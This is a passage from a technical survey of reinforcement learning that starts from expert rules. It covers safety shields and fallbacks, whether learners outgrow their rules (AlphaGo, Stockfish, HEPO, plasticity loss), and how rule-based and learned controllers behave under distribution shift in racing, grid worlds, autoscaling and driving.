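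SOOPER has an advantage if the rules fail in unfamiliar states. The rule-based driver from the beginning of this section would crash if it took over at 30 metres per second. An accurate model would predict the crash, so Q would rise as the learner sped up, and SOOPER would hand control to the rules while they could still stop the car.

In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues tested a hand-written fallback rule that simply braked the robot. The robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one used to train the learned fallback. The agent with the braking rule stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Both agents started from the same learned policy, but the one with the braking rule also used SAILR's override test instead of SOOPER's, so the brake may not be the only reason it learned more slowly.

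Two other agents started from random weights, one with the learned policy as its fallback and one with the braking rule. Neither learned the task within 200 episodes, so a safe fallback did not replace a warm start. Unlike a braking rule, which provides only safety, a rule policy that can do the task, even slowly, might provide both a safe fallback and a warm start.

### Missing hazards and overcautious rules

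Standing limits protect only against hazards that someone has specified. A mask for lava does not stop the agent from walking into a moving obstacle. In SOOPER, an unspecified hazard has no assigned cost and adds nothing to Φ, and in a shield, the automaton classifies it as safe. The full rule policy may have avoided such a hazard by accident, for example by always driving slowly. A learner that keeps only the explicit prohibitions loses this protection and may drive faster because that earns more reward.

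Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a shield requires at least an approximate model of which actions are dangerous, and argue that no method can avoid this requirement when the danger depends on the state of the environment. SAILR can improve its risk estimates with new data, but only for outcomes its designer has already labelled unsafe. The rules may also become unsafe when conditions change, and stricter enforcement cannot fix this.

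Overcautious limits cause the opposite problem. In Syed's experiment with falsified facts, the mask made the task impossible. More often, caution costs some performance. For SAILR, Wagener and colleagues bound the loss by

2P / (1 − γ)

plus the learner's own training error, where P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an override. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100. If P is 0.1, the agent could lose up to 20 of it. SPIBB has a similar weakness. When the baseline was poor and data were scarce, it did worse than ordinary learning, because it kept too much of a policy that was easy to improve.

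Better information can loosen a limit without making it less safe. If an engineer establishes that the water tank's inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, the shield can allow the valve to open at up to about 95 litres instead of 93. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces SPIBB's sharp threshold with a limit on how far the policy may change, and this limit is stricter where the data are less certain. The method takes more risks on uncertain actions but keeps a formal guarantee, and it performed significantly better than earlier methods.

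SOOPER loosens its limits automatically as its model improves. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues started it from each of three fallbacks, which differed in caution and initial performance. All three runs reached the best performance within the budget. A fixed mask does not loosen on its own, so an expert who writes an overcautious rule has to notice the mistake and correct it by hand.

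## Whether the learner can surpass its rules

An overcautious mask limits the agent's performance for as long as it stays in force. People sometimes claim more broadly that an agent that starts from expert rules will never get far beyond them. This could mean that the rules limit which policies the agent can represent, that they limit which policies it finds within its training budget, or that rules kept in force throughout training change which policy counts as best.

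### Three possible ceilings

In a small problem, the learner can keep a table with one value for every state and action. Such a table can express any preference in any state, so starting it from rules does not limit which policies it can represent. The standard convergence theorem for Q-learning also holds for any starting values. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its step size shrinks at a suitable rate, its estimates approach the true values and the influence of the rules disappears.

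A learner that starts from expert rules can take a long time to switch to a better action. Suppose that at some junction the rules' action always leads to a return of 0.70 and an untried action always leads to 0.82. A warm-started Q-learner begins with an estimate of 0.70 for the rules' action and 0 for the untried one. With a step size of 0.1, it must try the better action 19 times before that action's estimate is the higher of the two. If the agent picks one of its six actions at random 5 per cent of the time, this takes about 2,300 visits to the junction. If it stops exploring before then, it never switches. A learner that starts from scratch can get stuck in the same way if its starting values are pessimistic.

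Keeping the rules in the training objective has a different effect. Suppose the agent pays a KL penalty, with weight β, for departing from the rule policy. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is

π(a) ∝ π_rule(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

If the rule policy gives the worse action a probability of 0.9 and the better one 0.1, and β = 0.1, the best policy takes the better action only 27 per cent of the time, however long the agent trains. With β = 0.01, the best policy takes the better action more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the rule policy gives an action a probability of zero, the learner can never take it at any positive β. These limits apply whether the policy is stored in a table or a network. Potential-based shaping is an exception, because it can stay in place indefinitely without changing the optimal policy.

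When the rules determine a network's structure, they also limit what it can represent. A ProLoNet with ten checks can represent only policies that can be expressed with ten checks, unless it grows. An ordinary network that clones the rules avoids this limit, but there is no general guarantee that the influence of its starting point will fade. Some fine-tuning methods preserve that influence as a side effect. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that methods which penalise actions outside the collected data keep the learner near the region its starting policy visited, even if no copy of that policy is stored.

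| Possible ceiling | Table of values, continued exploration | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Policies the learner can represent | None, unless a mask forbids actions | Present if the rules fix a small structure |
| Policies it finds within its budget | Present, but fades with enough visits | Present, and may not fade |
| Policy that counts as best | Changes if a penalty stays in force | Changes if a penalty stays in force |

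### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The usual evidence for a ceiling on the learner's performance comes from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its early versions started from human games, which are demonstrations rather than rules. A network first learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

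*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and played only against itself. Before each move, it used its network to guide 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so training pushed the network towards the search's choices. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

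| Program | Starting point | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Random weights | 5,185 |

A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. It beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days and 4.9 million games against itself. The version in the table played 29 million games against itself and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

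The 100–0 result is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues tested two of the design changes on a fixed set of games, each raised AlphaGo's rating by about 600 points. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero. But besides starting from human data, it had handcrafted input features and used rollouts, fast simulated games that help estimate who is winning. The 327-point gap could come from any of these differences.

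Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human players. This imitator was stronger than the self-taught player at first, but fell behind within 24 hours. It was never trained further with reinforcement learning, so the result shows a limit of imitation alone rather than of warm starts. AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games and then from reinforcement learning, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. Starting from human games therefore did not hold it to human level, although it may have left it somewhat weaker than it could have been.

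AlphaGo Zero also relied on some human knowledge. It was given the rules of Go, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game, so it could simulate any sequence of moves perfectly. Its designers also matched the network to the grid of the board and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. They left out advice on how to play, including a heuristic in all earlier programs that stopped them from filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed spaces that keep stones alive. The program rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later played new ones more often. However, it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early and that an expert could have explained in a few lines.

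### Stockfish

The chess engine Stockfish is a better test of expert rules, because it used to judge positions with a hand-written formula based on concepts such as the placement and activity of the pieces. Stockfish searches many moves ahead and evaluates the position at the end of each line of play. On 6 August 2020, its developers added a small neural network, called NNUE, that could replace the formula. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 93 Elo points in 60,000 games on one processor thread, and about 89 in 40,000 games on eight. According to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, the next release, Stockfish 12, was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor, partly because the developers had also retuned the rest of the engine.

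The network beat the formula it learned from. In *Chess AI* (2021), its training target was the score the formula gave after a search of moderate depth, not the score it gave to the position itself. Suppose the formula rates a position as a pawn better for White, but a search finds that White loses a rook four moves later. The target is then the score after the loss, and the network learns to recognise such positions without searching. Like AlphaGo Zero, the network learns from a search that is stronger than the evaluation the search uses. *Chess AI* reports that the network took about twice as long per position as the formula, but its more accurate evaluations more than made up for this.

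The method also works in Chinese chess. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes a network trained on data from a very simple formula that mainly adds up values for pieces on particular squares. The engine with the network won 65 per cent of its games against the version with the formula, a lead of about 100 Elo points.

The hand-written formula remained in Stockfish for three more years. The developers kept it partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network, but it did not. By the end, the engine used it only when one side had a nearly decisive material advantage and speed mattered more than accuracy. According to *Stockfish's Remove classical evaluation*, the formula made up about a quarter of the engine's code, and deleting it weakened the engine by roughly 2 Elo points. A development build from 11 July 2023, *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux,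 compiled by Joost VandeVondele*, includes the deletion, though the project's wiki, as quoted on Lichess, dates it to August. The wiki also rates the formula about 250 points below the network. Version 16.1, which Stockfish's release notes describe as fully based on neural networks, was the first official release without the formula.

The Stockfish team also changed the training data. For version 14, it added billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing itself. For version 19, released in September 2026, it had a Leela network rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions. This suggests that the team considered Leela's scores better than those that originated with the formula. These changes do not show how much the old scores had limited the network, because the network's design changed in the same releases.

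Meanwhile, expert knowledge returned as network inputs chosen by people. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and the Stockfish team credits these with more accurate evaluations. Version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Training determines how much each input counts.

Stockfish shows that a network can far outperform the rules that supplied its first training data. However, the network learned from scored positions, not by reinforcement learning. It also had an exact simulator and a powerful search to correct the rules' mistakes, and a robot that clones a rule policy has neither.

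### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from such cases. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially.
2. Researchers usually plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. In that case, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system.
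3. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available.
4. Systems built around human knowledge improve at first but then level off, while search and learning keep improving with more computation.
5. Researchers should therefore prefer general methods that make use of computation.

Sutton goes further and advises researchers to build in methods for discovering knowledge, not the knowledge itself. *The bitter lesson of AI research* quotes a passage in which he lists symmetry among the things to leave out. AlphaGo Zero seems to fit his argument well, but it used the symmetries of the board, contrary to this advice.

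Sutton's argument concerns research strategy over years or decades. An engineer who has to deliver a controller next month on a fixed budget is in the situation described in the second premise, where he accepts that human knowledge helps.

A more serious objection is that interaction with the environment can be scarcer than computation. AlphaGo Zero could turn computation into experience because it had a perfect simulator. If a robot needed a minute for each attempt, 4.9 million attempts would take more than nine years without a break. Faster processors would not shorten those attempts, nor would they make users of the stop-smoking app respond sooner. A simulator can help, but somebody has to build it, and the agent may learn to exploit its errors. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprints Sutton's essay and asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson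 to hold. The answer probably depends largely on how easily the agent can get accurate experience.

The argument is also weaker for knowledge that fades during training. If the rules enter through a guide policy that is gradually withdrawn, a shrinking KL penalty or a set of starting weights, later training can in principle replace them. Stockfish's formula shaped the network's early training and then was no longer needed. A permanent mask or a heuristic that stays in the reward is much closer to the built-in knowledge that Sutton criticises.

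### Requiring improvement on the heuristic

Designers often leave a heuristic in the reward because agents learn badly without it, but the heuristic can keep an agent from finding a better policy. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that should walk fast. If the heuristic rewards it for walking like a human, the robot may never discover a faster gait that looks different.

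Their method, HEPO, first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, trains two policies at once. The heuristic policy, π_H, maximises only the heuristic reward. The other policy, π, solves

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where J is the return from the task itself and H the return from the heuristic. To enforce the constraint, HEPO trains π on the reward (1 + α)r + h, where r is the task reward, h is the heuristic reward and α is a weight of zero or more. If π does worse on the task than π_H, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If π does better, α falls. At α = 2, for example, the task reward counts three times as much as at α = 0. Each policy collects half of the data and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more interactions than ordinary PPO.

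Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with the heuristics that came with the benchmarks, using five random seeds per method. A HEPO run had a 62 per cent chance of beating a run trained on the heuristic alone, a modest but statistically significant advantage. With the training budgets used, runs that discarded the experts' knowledge and trained on the task reward alone generally did worse than runs trained on the heuristic alone.

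The advantage was larger with poor heuristics. Twelve graduate students each had a short time to write a reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained with the benchmark's own heuristic, HEPO averaged 0.94 across the students' rewards and PPO averaged 0.44. These averages leave out the most extreme runs. HEPO did significantly better than PPO with nine of the twelve rewards.

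Potential-based shaping and the heuristic-guided method of Cheng and colleagues both scored 0.00 in this test. Müller and colleagues had found that shaping can fail on a limited budget, despite the invariance theorem. The comparison also put both methods at a disadvantage, because it used the heuristic reward for a single step instead of the estimate of a state's long-term value that they are designed to use.

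Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO isn't guaranteed to reach the optimal policy, and their walking example shows why. Suppose the human-like gait scores 3 on the task and 5 on the heuristic, while a faster gait scores 4 and 2. The heuristic policy walks like a human, so π must score at least 3 on the task. Both gaits meet this requirement, but the human-like one has the higher total, 8 against 6, so it remains the best solution. The constraint prevents π from doing worse on the task than the heuristic policy, but H can still keep π from reaching the highest task score. To prevent this, a designer would also have to reduce the weight of H over time.

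### Warm starts and generalisation

A network may perform worse for having started with rules, even once they are no longer part of its training objective. Ash and Adams studied a similar effect in image classification in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). They trained one network on half of a data set until it stopped improving, then continued with the full set, and compared it with a network trained on all the data from the start. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on new ones. On a standard set of small photographs, its accuracy was 51.7 per cent against 56.2 with one training algorithm, and 74.4 against 78.0 with another.

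Both halves were random samples from the same set, so bad data cannot explain the difference. Even a few passes through the first half did damage. Logistic regression, a simpler model whose training cannot get stuck in an inferior solution, was not significantly harmed. As with the table of values, its starting point hardly mattered once it had all the data.

Ash and Adams's remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight by a factor λ below 1 and adds a little random noise before training continues. When data arrived in small batches, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting afresh each time, with much less training. This method may not suit networks translated from rules. In a KBANN network, a second-level rule with two satisfied conditions outputs 0.74. If all weights and biases were multiplied by 0.6, it would output only about 0.52, so the network would barely follow the rule.

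Ash and Adams also found that warm starts often helped when new data were scarce but could hurt as the amount grew. Starting from expert rules may well have similar effects, but Ash and Adams measured accuracy on unseen images, not the reward of an agent that collects its own data.

### Losing the capacity to learn

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new things. Researchers call this loss of plasticity and distinguish it from forgetting. *AltNet* (2025) gives a practical definition, under which a network has lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised one.

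In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In another experiment, the researchers used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Its performance rose for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, although the task never changed. After 20 million steps the robot failed every attempt, and most of the network's units had become inactive.

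The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to new random weights at every step. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it largely prevented the collapse. None of these agents started from rules, so the loss of plasticity is a risk of long training in general. It matters for warm starts because cloning the rules adds a period of training before the agent starts learning for itself.

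Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such a period can limit later improvement. They trained agents on recordings of a maze task for between 250,000 and 2 million updates, then let them continue in the environment. All started the second phase with similar scores, but those with more prior training improved less, and those with 1 or 2 million updates hardly improved at all. The agents with more training also had fewer active units. This is a correlation over 20 random seeds, and longer training could have affected the agents in other ways, such as through their critics.

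A second experiment gives better evidence that the policy network was part of the problem. Huang and colleagues copied the trained policy into a fresh network and kept the old critic. During the copying, they froze a random share of the new network's units to preserve their initial weights for later learning. Across 16 tasks, the copy raised the total score by 35 per cent with one learning algorithm and by 20 per cent with another. The score rose from 25 to 99 on one puzzle task but fell from 65 to 51 on a running task.

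The cause of plasticity loss remains unclear. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) links plasticity loss in PPO to the amount of random variation in the agent's actions. A designer who clones deterministic rules has to choose that amount, so the choice may affect later learning as well as exploration.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that cloning should stop once the copy performs about as well as the rules, even though a rule policy can produce unlimited recordings to train on. Longer cloning does not always prevent later improvement, however, since the heavily trained copy of AutoAscend still improved once a penalty kept it from forgetting.

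## Behaviour under distribution shift

Even the policy that scored highest in training can do worse than the rules it replaced when conditions in use differ from those in training. Experiments only partly support the common expectation that rules cope better with change because they were not fitted to particular training data. The outcome depends largely on what has changed.

### What can change

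Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break a single step of interaction into its parts. They write the joint probability of the state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r as

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

A separate mechanism produces each factor on the right, and a distribution shift is a change in at least one of these mechanisms. The factor p(s) counts as a separate mechanism only at the start of an attempt, because the dynamics determine all later states. In the grid task, the five kinds of shift might look like this:

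| What changes | Example | Effect on the five expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | A ball lies in front of the door | The agent gets stuck |
| Dynamics | The floor is slippery, and a step can carry the agent two tiles | The rule about lava directly ahead no longer protects it |
| Observations | The codes for "locked" and "open" are swapped | The agent heads for the box without fetching the key |
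| Reward | A ball now earns the reward and the box earns nothing | The agent still fetches the box |
| Implementation of the policy | The policy runs on a chip with lower numerical precision | Probably none |

The definition excludes changes that come from learning. If an agent improves and starts to reach new rooms, its data look different, but the environment has not shifted. The definition also excludes regular movement. Obstacles that always move one tile per step keep producing new observations, but the dynamics shift only if the obstacles begin to move differently, for example two tiles at a time.

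Two shifts can cancel out in an agent's observations. In one of Wibowo and colleagues' examples, an agent starts on the left in 70 per cent of attempts. Later it starts on the right in 70 per cent of attempts, but its camera image is now mirrored, so it still appears to start on the left 70 per cent of the time. A monitor that checks only the observations would detect no change until the agent moved.

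Wibowo and colleagues argue that researchers who claim robustness should specify which changes the claim covers, because methods that withstand one kind of shift often fail under another. They also distinguish changes that occur between training and use from changes that occur during use. In most experiments in this area, the change occurs between training and use, and the agent does not continue learning afterwards.

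*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tests a shift in dynamics alone. The agent sees a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and flips one cell per step. A hidden law then updates every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The agent has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0. Pan trained seven learning methods under some laws and tested them under others, and all seven did worse under the new laws. A DQN agent's success rate, for example, fell from 7.3 to 4.8 per cent.

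Pan also tested a hand-designed controller that keeps a list of possible laws and updates their probabilities after each step. It did much better than the trained agents in both conditions, but its success rate still fell from 27.3 to 20.2 per cent. The test may simply have been harder than the training, since 22 of the 30 new laws produce chaotic behaviour.

### Three separate questions

Claims that rules are more robust often run together three questions:

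- Do fixed rules transfer to new conditions better than trained networks?
- Do programmatic policies, which are readable programs whoever or whatever wrote them, transfer better than networks?
- Does a network that started from rules keep whatever robustness the rules had?

The experiments with racing cars and grid worlds test programs under distribution shift, and those with cloud servers and road traffic test fixed rules. The most important case for warm starts is a network that started from rules, but none of the studies cited here tests that case directly.

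### Programs on unfamiliar race tracks

The best-known case for programs comes from TORCS, a car-racing simulator. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used DDPG, a reinforcement-learning method for continuous actions, to train a neural network to drive, then searched for short programs that imitated the network.

No expert wrote these programs, but the researchers supplied a template that required each one to switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard control engineering tool that computes an action from the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error. Without the template, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap.

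One resulting program controls acceleration. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise for 0.40. The acceleration is

3.97 × error + 0.01 × sum of recent errors + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed)

where the error is the target minus the current engine speed. The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

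The networks were faster than the programs on the two training tracks, but on four new tracks every network crashed and every program finished. The programs also steered more smoothly. On the easier training track, the standard deviation of their steering was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the network.

Verma and colleagues also tested a shift in observations by randomly blocking the readings for engine speed and track position, the two sensors the programs depend on. On the easier track, with a blocking probability of 50 per cent, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976. At 90 per cent, the network crashed after 17 metres and the program after 200.

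A later paper, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), weakens half of the evidence from the new tracks. It reports that DDPG could not reliably learn to finish a lap on two of the four tracks, Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen, even when it trained on them. A network trained elsewhere may therefore crash on these two tracks because they are too hard for DDPG, and not just because they are unfamiliar.

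### A more cautious reward

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs transferred because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained networks with a reward that favours caution:

reward = V × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

Here V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the middle of the track. The original experiments used β = 1, and the cautious version uses β = 0.5. For a car in the middle of the track, driving faster increases the original reward if the car points within 45 degrees of the track's direction. Under the cautious reward, the limit is about 27 degrees. Beyond these limits, slowing down increases the reward.

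The lap times below are in minutes and seconds. The figures for programs and original networks come from Verma and colleagues, who trained three of each per track.

| Track | Programs | Original networks | Cautious networks | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
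| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | all 4 |

Between 69 and 100 per cent of the networks that had learned their training track also finished the new tracks. A neural network can therefore transfer in this simulator if its reward discourages reckless speed.

However, most of the cautious networks never learned their training track. Only about three in ten of all training runs produced a driver that could finish a given new track. This is partly just a matter of needing more training runs, since a designer can see on the training track which networks have failed and discard them. But it also means that the perfect score on Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen is based on only four networks. If the true transfer rate were one half, there would still be a one in sixteen chance of all four succeeding.

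Speed explains the results better for Aalborg than for G-Track-1. The cautious networks were faster than the programs on Aalborg and still transferred every time. On G-Track-1, they were 16 seconds slower than the programs, yet about a quarter of them crashed on the new tracks, while all the programs finished. The template may have helped the programs there in some other way, perhaps through smoother steering.

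### Fewer inputs, larger grids

Rajabpour and colleagues also re-examined Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves and picks up or puts down markers. Earlier work had found that programs trained on 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 grids transferred to 100 by 100 grids, while neural networks did not. But the programs received input only from the cells next to the agent, whereas one of the networks received the entire grid. Another network had the same restricted input as the programs but also had a recurrent memory, which made it harder to train.

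Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple PPO network the restricted view and its own last action. The last action matters because some situations look identical from close up. For example, an agent going up a staircase can have the same view as one going down. The scores are average returns, with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Programs, small grid | Programs, 100×100 | Simple network, small grid | Simple network, 100×100 |
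|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Topping off markers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvesting | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The network matched or beat the programs on every task. An agent that sees only neighbouring cells can solve a maze of any size by following the right-hand wall, whereas one that sees the whole grid can learn patterns that exist only in small grids.

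Human knowledge remains relevant despite this result. Someone had to know that the neighbouring cells and the last action were enough, and that a racing car should slow down when badly aligned. In both cases, the knowledge entered through the inputs or the reward instead of the form of the policy.

In a parking task, whether the programs or the DQN networks handled the shift better depends on the measure. The agent had to leave a space between two cars, and the gap was narrower in the test than in training. The programs' success rate fell from 26 to 16 per cent, and the networks' fell from 86 to 18 per cent. The networks' rate fell much further but was still slightly higher in the test. However, two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

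Rajabpour and colleagues think programs have a real advantage in tasks that require a data structure such as a queue. They built a maze with too few walls for wall-following to work. A search guided by a language model wrote a program for breadth-first search, which explores all nearby cells before more distant ones. The program solved the maze at 20 by 20 and at 100 by 100. A recurrent network scored about 0.1 at both sizes, so it failed to learn the task at all, rather than learning it and failing to transfer. The program relied on being able to jump between distant cells, and the result comes from a single run.

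### A fixed rule for cloud servers

All of these programs came out of a search. For rules that engineers wrote and companies actually use, a better test is autoscaling, which adjusts how many copies of an online service are running. More copies cost more money, but too few make the service slow. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers, includes this rule:

new number of copies = current number × (processor load ÷ 70), rounded up

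The load is a percentage, and the number of copies must be between 1 and 10. If three copies run at 90 per cent load, the rule gives 3 × 90/70 = 3.9, so it starts a fourth copy.

In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared this rule with six reinforcement-learning algorithms in a simulator. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds on "variable" traffic, which drifts up and down at random, then tested the agents on that traffic and on five other patterns without further training. A violation is a 15-second step in which the service responds too slowly or produces too many errors.

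The rule was the cheapest viable controller on all six patterns. (DDPG cost about half as much, but only because it always ran a single copy, which made the service unusable on most patterns.) On constant, periodic and steadily rising traffic, the rule and the two best learners, PPO and SAC, had no violations. They differed on the other three patterns:

| Traffic | Violations: rule | Violations: PPO | Violations: SAC | Extra cost of PPO | Extra cost of SAC |
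|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable (training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| Sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

On bursty traffic, the learners clearly gave better service. Their reward penalises one violation as much as running an extra copy for 100 steps. PPO ran about half a copy more than the rule on average. Over a test of 240 steps, the penalty for this is little more than that for one violation, and PPO avoided sixteen violations. PPO was therefore the better controller as measured by the reward, but a company that cares mainly about cost would prefer the rule.

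Zhang and colleagues also state that learning helps with sudden spikes, but in their own results the rule had the fewest violations there. The learners' results varied so much between seeds that the difference could be due to chance.

They explain the rule's strength by noting that it never trained on any traffic and so could not overfit. A fixed rule can't forget or overfit, but it can still be badly suited to new conditions, and this rule's violations rose from 0 on steady traffic to 30 on bursty traffic. The rule reacts to load only after it has risen. Suppose one copy is running and requests suddenly triple, so that processor use reaches 100 per cent. The rule sets the number of copies to two, measures again 15 seconds later, and only then raises it to three.

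The learners may have been undertrained. They trained for 50,000 steps, about 208 simulated hours, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could narrow the gaps. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. DDPG averages 989 violations in a test that has only 240 steps, and the reported costs are far too low for the stated price of one cent per copy per step. The absolute numbers are therefore doubtful, though the rankings may well be right.

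### Rule-based driving

Road traffic is a harder test because other drivers react. The nuPlan simulator recreates 15-second scenes from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner built mainly on rules that won nuPlan's 2023 public competition against 24 other entries, many of which used learning.

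The rules extend an older formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the safety margin, while a and δ are constants. With δ = 4, a car at half its target speed with a gap of twice the safety margin accelerates at 0.69a. If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, its acceleration falls to −0.06a, so the car begins to slow down.

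The rule-based planner, called PDM-Closed, works in five steps:

1. Find the lanes that lead to the destination and follow their centre line.
2. Use the formula to draw up 15 plans, with five target speeds and three positions in the lane.
3. Simulate each plan for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps their speed and direction.
4. Score the plans for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and choose the best.
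5. Brake hard if even the best plan leads to a collision within two seconds.

The competition entry added a learned component because entrants also had to predict what a human driver would do. That component changed only the part of each plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's steering and speed control does not use that part, so the rules determined how the car drove.

On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 with reacting traffic, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72. Dauner and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that rules generalise badly. But the benchmark suited the rules, because PDM-Closed scores its plans by criteria very close to the benchmark's own and uses the same Intelligent Driver Model as the other cars in the simulator. Most scenes also require little more than staying in a lane.

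In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) altered nuPlan scenes to create 80 rare and difficult ones, which they call interPlan. They added accident sites, construction zones, badly parked cars and pedestrians who step into the road, and changed some routes so that the car had to switch lanes. They did not retrain any of the planners.

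| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

The rules still outscored the networks in the new scenes, but they did not solve them. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, yet it scored 62 in scenes that required a lane change because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. At accident sites, it stopped behind the wrecks and scored zero. The rules therefore led by failing more safely than the networks, which often left the road or hit something.

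Hallgarten and colleagues then let a language model choose between manoeuvres, such as "merge left" or "overtake obstacle", while PDM-Closed planned the exact movement. With the small model Llama-7B, the score rose to 53. The car now reached the right lane in 43 per cent of the lane-change scenes but avoided collisions in only 87 per cent of them, compared with 100 per cent for the rules alone.

### Driving in 2025 and 2026

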